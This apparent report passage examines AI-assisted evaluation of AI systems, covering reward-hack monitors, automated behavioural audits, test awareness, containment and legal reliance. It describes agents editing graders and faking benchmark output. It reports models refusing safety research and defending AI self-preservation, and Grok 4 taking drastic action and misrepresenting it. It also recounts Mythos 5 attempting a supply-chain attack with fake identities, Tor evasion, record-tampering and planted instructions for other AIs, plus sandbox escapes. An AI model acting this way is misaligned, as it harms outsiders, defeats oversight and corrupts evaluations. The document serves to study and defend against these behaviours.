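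This is strong evidence that an agent can choose useful changes when it has a fast, trustworthy score to work towards. It is weaker evidence about evaluation, where the score itself often needs improving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric and the validation data in four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison favoured the experts because they had worked with the metric.

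The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much repeated runs varied, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more exposed to the best-of-20 problem.

There is also little evidence that developers let agents make the larger decisions. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR assessment of agents inside four leading laboratories that found no case of a laboratory letting agents decide its research priorities or spending. In the paper's own experiments, agents proposed five inexpensive tests of ideas from a recent paper. On average, a team of agents did not propose measurably better tests than a single agent using the same model.

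### HackBench: locating the cheating

If people can't read every transcript of an improvement loop, another model has to check them for cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch*, the paper behind AutoBenchmark, tests this with HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts from agents doing machine learning research. Each transcript contains at least one reward hack, an action that raises the score without doing the intended work. One agent returned dummy text while a test was timing its software, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. Another edited the grader to keep its best run instead of the average.

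Only 41 of the transcripts contain hacks that agents committed on their own. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, so the researchers created the other 128 by editing transcripts:

1. They took a real transcript.
2. A language model inserted commands that carried out a chosen type of hack.
3. The model changed the later outputs that those commands would have affected, so that the transcript stayed consistent.
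4. Two other models checked the result, and people settled their disagreements.

The monitor must identify the exact commands that make up the hack. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is a hack. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are hacks, and recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flags. F1 combines the two. The table shows five of the eight monitors, with scores averaged over transcripts.

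| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3 |

Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands in an average transcript. It could have missed a smaller share of whole dishonest runs, because finding one command out of several is enough to alert a person. HackBench contains no honest runs, so it cannot measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm. The natural examples may also be easier than average to find, since GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates, and any hack it missed was left out.

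These results are a reason for caution about a finding in *TasteVal*, where an auditor based on Opus 5.5 flagged none of the official submissions from the four leading models, including Opus 5.5 itself. People confirmed every case the auditor did flag, but that check removes only false alarms and does not find hacks the auditor missed.

### Keeping the test outside the loop

The main protection against inflated scores is a sealed test set, which the agent never sees and nobody uses to choose a version. The agent can use a separate validation set without limit. *TasteVal*, for example, gives the model validation scores but takes the final result from hidden test questions. The sealed set would need about 950 questions to give an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 3 points, assuming that the two systems differ on 11% of them, as A and B did. If the agent sees the sealed score and then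 makes further changes, confirming the new version requires new questions.

Before the agent starts, evaluators should also set the main metric, the number of questions and the smallest gain worth having. They should also decide how to score cheating, since that choice greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent can still explore other metrics, but anything it finds with them needs a fresh test. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a similar habit in a version of Opus 5 that had to think for longer between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

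The agent that makes a change should not be the one that approves it. *ARIS* (2026) describes a research system with three rounds of checks. The first looks for faults in the experiment, and the second marks each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim that depends on a faulty experiment cannot be marked as fully supported until the fault is fixed. In the third round, a reviewer compares the finished paper with the raw results. The paper recommends using a reviewer from a different model family than the model that did the work.

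A separate evaluator also needs its own copy of the test software that the agent cannot change. In an early trial of *PostTrainBench*, an agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its score.

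## Audits by AI and errors the auditor may share with the system it tests

Some evaluations test an AI system's behaviour rather than its abilities, such as whether it would lie to a user or sabotage its developer's work. Evaluators have to put the system in situations where it could do these things and see what it does. In an automated behavioural audit, other language models do this work. One model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays everyone and everything in it except the system under test, called the target. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour. Anthropic adopted these audits because its researchers had more behaviours to test than they could examine by hand.

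### How Petri and Bloom work

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. An audit works as follows:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to explore. In one kind, the target comes across private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.
2. The auditor turns the seed into a scene. It writes the target's standing instructions and defines its tools, such as email or file search.
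3. The auditor plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. Another model, the realism classifier, checks each of the auditor's turns and asks for a rewrite if something looks implausible.
5. If the target refuses or remarks that this looks like a test, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
6. Judge models score the transcript for traits such as deceiving the user, helping with misuse and taking drastic action that nobody requested.

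In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 seeds once per target, producing 362 transcripts for each target. Three judges from different developers scored each transcript. When the researchers read Grok 4's transcripts, they repeatedly found the model taking drastic action on its own initiative and misrepresenting it when questioned.

The scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. The seeds create opportunities for misbehaviour, so a different set would produce different rates.

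Bloom, another Anthropic tool, examines one behaviour in depth. The evaluator describes the behaviour, such as flattery. A model works out what it would look like in practice and writes varied scenarios that might bring it out. Bloom then runs these scenarios on the target, and a judge scores how strongly the behaviour appears in each. Anthropic has connected Bloom to Petri, so evaluators can search widely with Petri and use Bloom to follow up what they find.

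### How often auditors find planted flaws

Measuring how much an auditor misses requires models with known flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It wrote about 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

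| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Many openings for the target's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |

Ten guesses per run is generous. The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because every model had a flaw. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor might find more flaws.

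The 30.9% is Haiku's success rate when reading transcripts that Petri had produced from its standard seeds, not Petri's own detection rate. Many of those seeds involve high-stakes sabotage and have little to do with the planted flaws. The transcripts still helped Haiku detect some flaws, such as excessive deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 without. They made it worse at detecting a planted preoccupation with animal welfare, where its successes fell from 60 runs to 37.

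Success also depended on how the researchers planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. A flaw that arises by accident probably has no document describing it, so the lower success rates may be the better guide to how often an audit would find one.

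An auditor that can only talk to the system it tests is at a disadvantage. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested whether an agent could identify models deliberately retrained to cause harm. With false alarms allowed on 1% of harmless models, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful ones when it had all its tools, including access to the training data, but 1.4% when it could only question the models.

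Auditors can also read the records of what agents have already done. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model flagged 81.5% of unsafe records and 11.8% of safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 records were unsafe, a model with those rates would flag about 82 unsafe records and 1,168 safe ones. People would have to review 1,250 records, of which only about one in 15 would be unsafe, and the model would leave about 18 unsafe records unflagged.

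### AISI's search for research sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used an adapted version of Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The four targets were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant at an AI company and had to help change, improve or monitor a model. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model being changed was the target itself, and whether the target worked alone or with a user. Some purposes were likely to provoke resistance, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself.

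The study found no confirmed sabotage. A judge model flagged a small share of the transcripts. People reviewed a subset of the flagged transcripts, and all of that subset were false alarms. In most, the target had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. The researchers had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the judge on, so they could not measure how much it would miss. They also acknowledged that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

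Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with the safety research. Sometimes they argued that a model's self-preservation was legitimate, and sometimes that an AI should not take part in its own training without human approval.

The auditor was told that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment, and it sometimes distorted the tests by making harmless tasks contentious. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training the model to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. Targets sometimes refused the altered version, and anyone who looked only at the refusal rate would have blamed them rather than the auditor.

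### Targets that recognise a test

A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of suspicion. The environment can look fake, for instance when a tool returns an implausible result. The task itself can also raise suspicion, since few real users ask a model to make another AI less inclined to preserve itself.

To make the environment more convincing, AISI imitated the tools and request patterns of Claude Code. It then ran ordinary work tasks there and asked the models to distinguish the results from its staff's real Claude Code sessions. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained much easier to recognise, and the models often cited the high stakes as the reason.

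AISI's auditor could also go back and try again when a target voiced suspicion, so AISI measured the rate of suspicion in the last conversation, in any conversation and on average across conversations. If a target mentions a test in its first conversation but not in the second, these rates are 0%, 100% and 50%. Overall, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but AISI could not see its full reasoning.

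The realism classifier and rewritten seeds in *Petri 2.0* reduced stated suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, which would take a rate of 30% down to about 16%. Anthropic expects unstated suspicion to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets missed them, so part of the apparent improvement in their behaviour came from a weaker test.

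Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code makes its simulations more convincing. In Anthropic's experiment, a judge model picked the more realistic of two coding sessions, one simulated and one real, so a perfect imitation would be picked about 50% of the time. The judge picked the simulation 4.6% of the time when the auditor lacked these materials and 32.8% of the time when it had them.

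Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 report more misaligned behaviour when the company reduced the models' awareness of being tested, but in some other models lower awareness went with less concerning behaviour. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that every model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Errors that models have in common

A second auditor is useful only if it catches faults that the first misses. Suppose two auditors each miss 100 of 1,000 faults. If their errors are independent, about 10 faults (1%) go undetected. If they miss the same 100, all 100 (10%) go undetected and the second auditor adds nothing. If the correlation between their errors is r, the share that goes undetected is 0.01 + 0.09r.

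The correlation can be strong in ordinary grading. The nine judges that were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones had a correlation of about 0.39, by the usual formula 9 / (1 + 8r) = 2.2. If the two auditors' errors were that correlated, about 4.5% of the faults in the example would escape both, over four times as many as if their errors were independent.

It is less certain that auditors have more difficulty with models like themselves. The argument is that an auditor trained on similar data may fail to flag problems in behaviour it would produce itself. *AuditBench* cannot test this because a Claude model audited versions of Llama. In AISI's study, Sonnet 4.5 audited all four targets, including itself, so there was no other auditor to compare it with.

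Human colleagues also share blind spots, and evaluators can choose more varied AI auditors. *Petri 2.0*, for example, uses models from several developers. Varying the method may help as much, since the same Haiku auditor found some flaws better through chat and others better through Petri's transcripts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

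### Leniency towards other models

The grading experiments showed that judge models tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. The evidence that they also excuse dangerous behaviour is indirect. In AISI's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 refused about as often when another model was being changed as when they themselves were, so some of their objections seem to concern the treatment of AI systems in general. A judge model with similar objections might be lenient toward a target that resisted correction.

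These refusals were open, though, and a model that declines to do research may still score a transcript honestly. The false alarms in the AISI study also show that the judge was sometimes too suspicious, although they don't show what it missed.

Evaluators can look for leniency, as they can with ordinary answers, by comparing how judge models from different developers score the same transcripts. People can then grade a sample to determine which judge is right.

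### Text that sways the judge

A judge has to read what the target wrote, so the target's words can influence the verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made small changes to harmful text that led safety judges to call it harmless. A model that did this on its own initiative during an audit would be more worrying, because it could hide the behaviour the audit was meant to find.

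Human reviewers, like judge models, can be persuaded. When AISI's reviewers dismissed the judge's flags, they relied partly on the target's explanations, and a skilful saboteur would also have good explanations. Unlike a human reviewer, a judge model can be copied, so someone can try thousands of wordings on the copy and then use one that works wherever that judge is deployed.

Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that evaluators should treat a target's outputs and reasoning as untrusted and protect the systems that record them. Rein adds that current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. In one OpenAI case, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and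 a half hours.

The most practical defence is to check what the target did as well as how it explained itself. A judge can compare the files before and after a task, which gives it evidence that does not depend on how the target words its report, provided that the target could not tamper with the record.

### An auditor with aims of its own

An auditor might also have a motive to make an audit fail. AISI's staff saw a mild version of this in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format test scenario descriptions because the research involved deception. It also refused to help edit transcripts to make models believe they were in real use until a researcher added a written justification, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even with the justification.

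These are anecdotes, and a refusal does limited damage because it is visible. The more serious concern is an auditor that appears to cooperate but asks easy questions or leaves out what it finds. AISI found no confirmed sabotage in its scenarios, which is modest evidence that the models it tested don't do this. It is weaker evidence about newer models, which may be better at recognising tests.

Some refusals come from safeguards rather than the model's aims. Researchers auditing maliciously retrained models used Claude Sonnet because safeguards on the more capable Opus 4 blocked discussion of dangerous weapons and ciphers. Whatever the cause, an evaluator needs to know which tests the auditor skipped. Deliberately planted flaws can reveal a careless or uncooperative auditor, unless it recognises that they were planted and works harder on them. A second auditor from another developer and human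 review of randomly chosen transcripts give some protection against this.

### What METR's reviewers added

Human reviewers still need good evidence, but they can question whether an audit would have found a problem at all. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's ability to detect problems, which the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened.

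Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that an undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The second claim rests partly on an alignment assessment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that the company had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may have found real gaps, but all the doubts about AI auditors described above apply to it.

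METR's reviewers had access to the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

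Their reason for agreeing matters because it will stop applying as models become more capable. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, every more capable model has to be assessed again, and any conclusion that it is safe will have to rely more on a reassuring audit.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report, whether human or AI, did not have those examples. The review was still fairly light, and it relied only on the internal report, so the reviewers could not run their own tests. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's feedback.

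In November, METR had much more access for a different assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could check less of the reasoning this time because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

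Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the investigators as well as the company, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly investigators. Cotra, who works with METR, accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time rule out full disclosure.

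Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The October review shows that METR can reach unwelcome conclusions and get them published, but it does not answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic had the right to stop publication.

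## How government bodies use AI in testing, and keeping the tests contained

Government institutes use AI to grade answers and search transcripts, while people choose the tests and decide what the results mean. Some tests give capable agents real computers and internet access, so evaluators also have to protect people outside the test. In July 2026, agents in a British government test tried to trick strangers into running malicious code.

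### What the British and American institutes do

The UK's AISI uses language models to search transcripts for refusals and cheating, and to act as auditor and judge in sabotage tests. In July, AISI also described an exercise in which its engineers used leading models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. The models produce findings in all these jobs, and staff review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability result.

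AISI doesn't decide whether a developer may release a model. It cannot legally require companies even to share their models, so it depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) confirmed that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. A mistake by one of its AI graders would result in bad advice, which could do harm only if a person, such as a developer or minister, acted on it.

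The US centre, CAISI, has used language models to search its transcripts for cheating, and its staff checked every successful case. (Its name has since changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) In July it worked with AISI on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured whether Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The institutes concluded that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

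Outside companies build some of the American tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testing remains voluntary for developers, including under the framework for hacking capabilities that the White House finalised in August.

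No government is publicly known to run evaluations without human oversight, but the public record is incomplete. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration told the US centre in June to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. Publication did not stop altogether, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out six weeks later.

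Human oversight can also be limited to staff designing a test, approving it and reading the records afterwards, with nobody watching it run. This was roughly the situation at AISI in July.

### Official guidance on automated evaluation

The most detailed American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. As far as the public record shows, the guidance is still a draft, and the international guidance from July still links to that version. Even a final version would be voluntary, so a supplier who claims to meet "the NIST standard" for AI evaluation is overstating the guidance's status.

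The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to justify automated grading as a design decision and to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It ranks this validation among the most important procedural changes when moving away from human grading. The reason is that evaluators tend to drift towards testing whatever a machine can score. For example, an agency testing whether a chatbot gives good advice about benefits can easily check whether it names the right form. It is harder to score whether a worried claimant would understand the answer, which probably matters more.

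The Network sees automated tests as a baseline or a first screen, with periodic human review. It also accepts AI help in some other steps, such as improving the prompts for the system under test. When a language model does this, evaluators should tune the prompts on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results only on the rest. They should also keep the logs of both the system under test and the judge model, because without the judge's logs nobody could later work out why an answer failed.

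This guidance leaves out tests of agents. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers agents as well as older kinds of machine learning. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own aims. NIST invited comments on the draft until 6 October and told contributors that staff might use AI to summarise or analyse the comments. In November, NIST opened comments on another draft, about uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves what a person can do compared with, for instance, an internet search (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

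### Hidden test data in NIST's AITE programme

NIST also runs tests itself. In a July road map, NIST (2026) set out its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps the test data secret to try to prevent contamination. An outside organisation supplies an original dataset and a task, and a developer volunteers a model. NIST tests the model in a closed environment and publishes its score on a leaderboard, with the metric and a measure of uncertainty. Developers can compare their models on the same questions without being able to train on them.

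NIST's evaluation programme is small so far, having started with three tests and results from one model. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

NIST eventually wants AITE to include hundreds of tests, handle sensitive government data and "be fully automated". The last phrase probably means that the tests would run without manual work, because the road map doesn't mention AI judges or automatic decisions based on the scores, and a fixed script can grade many image tasks. Even so, this plan comes closer to evaluation without people than any of the other official plans.

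A bigger gap in the road map is that it doesn't explain how NIST would keep test questions hidden when it evaluates closed commercial models. These models usually run on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there.

### The incident at AISI

The agents in AISI's July incident were the systems being tested. AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network that resembles a real one, with an existing range. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

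AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, agents did things on the live internet that were outside the task.

| System under test | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to hide malicious code in software that other people trust, which is called a supply-chain attack. It researched the maintainers of a real open-source project and submitted the code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It then created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

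The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find and follow.

Nine runs in 43 is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave like this, because the conditions were unusual and the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

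AISI has found no real-world harm. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. It calls the test a controlled evaluation, but the people who stopped the attack had not agreed to take part.

### How AISI noticed and what it changed

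On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then used automated scanners and expert readers to search all the runs.

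The response to the alert was fast, but the alert came on Tuesday, three days after the unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July. General network monitoring raised it, because AISI had nothing monitoring the evaluation itself. An agent that didn't need Tor might have continued for longer.

AISI identifies several causes. The task was hard and the agents were persistent. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment soon enough. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. Faulty tasks can therefore be dangerous as well as misleading, although some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed.

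AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports on 1 October that most testing could resume, after work supported by the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. It had made three changes:

- Tighter network controls. Internet access now needs a specific justification. It was previously standard in AISI's cyber tests.
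- Monitoring while a test runs. The aim is to flag or block actions outside the task as they happen.
- Redesigned tests. Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

These changes reduce realism. A human attacker can use the whole internet, so a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. Simulated websites and stored copies of common tools can restore some realism, but a model may notice that they are fake.

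### Whether the model thought it was a simulation

Mythos 5's behaviour might be excusable if it took its targets for characters in the exercise. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model's reasoning often described the people as simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where its answers to direct questions indicated that an attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other developers gave similar results.

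The excuse is therefore weak, although nobody can be sure what the model took to be real during the original run. The finding also complicates monitoring, because a monitor that reads "this is only a simulation" in a model's reasoning may dismiss an attack on a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

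Newer models have not removed the risk. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a post on the July incident, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### Similar incidents in companies' tests

AISI had granted internet access on purpose, but in four incidents involving Anthropic's models, the access was accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

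Anthropic's search for these cases also tests how well AI can check evaluation records. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. An AI agent that helped find the relevant transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and the missing set contained the fourth incident, from January.

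The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. A person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 800 working years to read them, so automation was the only realistic option. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

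Finding all four incidents doesn't show that the scan would catch nearly every such incident, because a scan that caught only 70% would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 24%). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it ran the scan. Planting invented incidents of other kinds would have better tested what the scan could miss.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* refers to reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised the Hugging Face website. SoftwareSeni, a weaker source, says two experimental models did this to steal the answers to an evaluation. If so, the incident threatened the test's validity as well as an outside company's security. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident as one reason for strengthening the security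 of its research environments and its monitoring of models' reasoning.

### What carries over to an evaluation agent

None of these incidents shows an AI evaluator attacking anyone. An evaluation agent would normally be less dangerous than the agents in AISI's test, because its job doesn't involve hacking and its safeguards can stay on.

Other conditions could easily recur with an evaluation agent, which also has a goal and often has to deal with code that fails, as EvalAgent did. An agent told to get a benchmark working by morning might install an unsafe package or use a password it finds in a file. It usually has more access than the system it tests, because it needs keys for paid services, control of the test machines and permission to record results. People often use such an agent so that they don't have to watch the tests themselves.

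The evaluation agent also reads what the system under test writes. Mythos 5 left instructions for other AI systems to follow. An evaluation agent that read such instructions in a transcript might carry them out using its own credentials. A harmful system could then act through the evaluator, even from inside a well-sealed sandbox.

### A checklist for containment

A public body that lets an agent run its tests needs at least five protections.

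1. Isolation. Keep the evaluation agent and the system under test in separate sandboxes, and block all outside connections except to approved addresses. Try to reach the internet from inside before every series of runs, because a sandbox that should be offline may not be. Agents that need current software documentation, as EvalAgent did, can use a stored copy.

2. Least privilege. Give the agent only the access that the job requires. Its credentials should work for one evaluation and expire when that evaluation ends. It should be able to read transcripts and grading code but not change them, and separate accounts for each run make it harder for one agent to use what another left behind.

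3. Live monitoring. Watch network traffic and commands as well as the agent's explanations, using a monitor that the agent cannot alter. Someone must be on duty to receive the alerts for as long as the agent is running, including at weekends.

4. Authority to stop. Name a person who can end a run without permission from the team that wants the results. Noticing a problem is not enough. In the OpenAI case that Rein describes, the run continued for hours after a person had begun reviewing the alert. Software should halt the run automatically if nobody answers an alert in time. Stopping should also cancel the agent's credentials, and staff should then look for accounts or messages that it has left elsewhere.

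5. Protection of sensitive test data. Keep hidden questions and answer keys where the system under test cannot reach them, and remove details about staff and the organisation from the test environment. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, the likely identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures. Transcripts of dangerous tests need the same protection, since they may contain working attacks. If the evaluation agent runs on a commercial model, everything it reads may pass through that developer's servers, so a government could end up sending its secret questions to the company whose model it is testing.

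## Whether a public body may lawfully rely on an evaluation run by AI

Public bodies use test results to choose AI systems to buy, approve systems for public service and act against developers whose models look dangerous. No general American or European rule stops officials from using AI to run the tests. But an official usually has to make the decision, and the agency has to be able to explain it. No court is known to have ruled on a decision that rested on one AI system's evaluation of another, so lawyers have to argue from cases about other kinds of evaluation.

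### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs American federal agencies, requires courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had scrapped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without properly explaining why. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

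The standard allows imperfect tests. In the earlier grading example, a judge model scored system A 2 points higher than system B. If an official buys A "because it scored higher", the official has not explained how the score supports the choice. A proper explanation would include why the test measures what the agency needs and why the 2-point gap reflects more than error.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, adds another duty. The official who picks the winner of a negotiated contract may use other people's analysis, but the decision must represent that official's "independent judgment", with documented reasons. A losing bidder can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which applies the APA standard.

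### Whether an AI tool displaces judgment

Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* describes an official who is short of staff and time. An AI tool rates the proposals, writes a fifty-page report and recommends a winner. The official sees no obvious errors and adopts the report. The file is full of ratings and explanations, but nobody at the agency can say why the tool weighed the facts as it did. The vendor controls the model, and the licence may prevent the agency from seeing the model's logs.

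Officials have long relied on teams of evaluators without reconstructing their reasoning, and courts accept this. Tillipman agrees, but points out that an official can question a human evaluator or send the work back. Tillipman would therefore require an AI tool to give readable reasons, follow the published criteria and link each conclusion to the proposal. Evaluators would also have to be able to question and reject its output.

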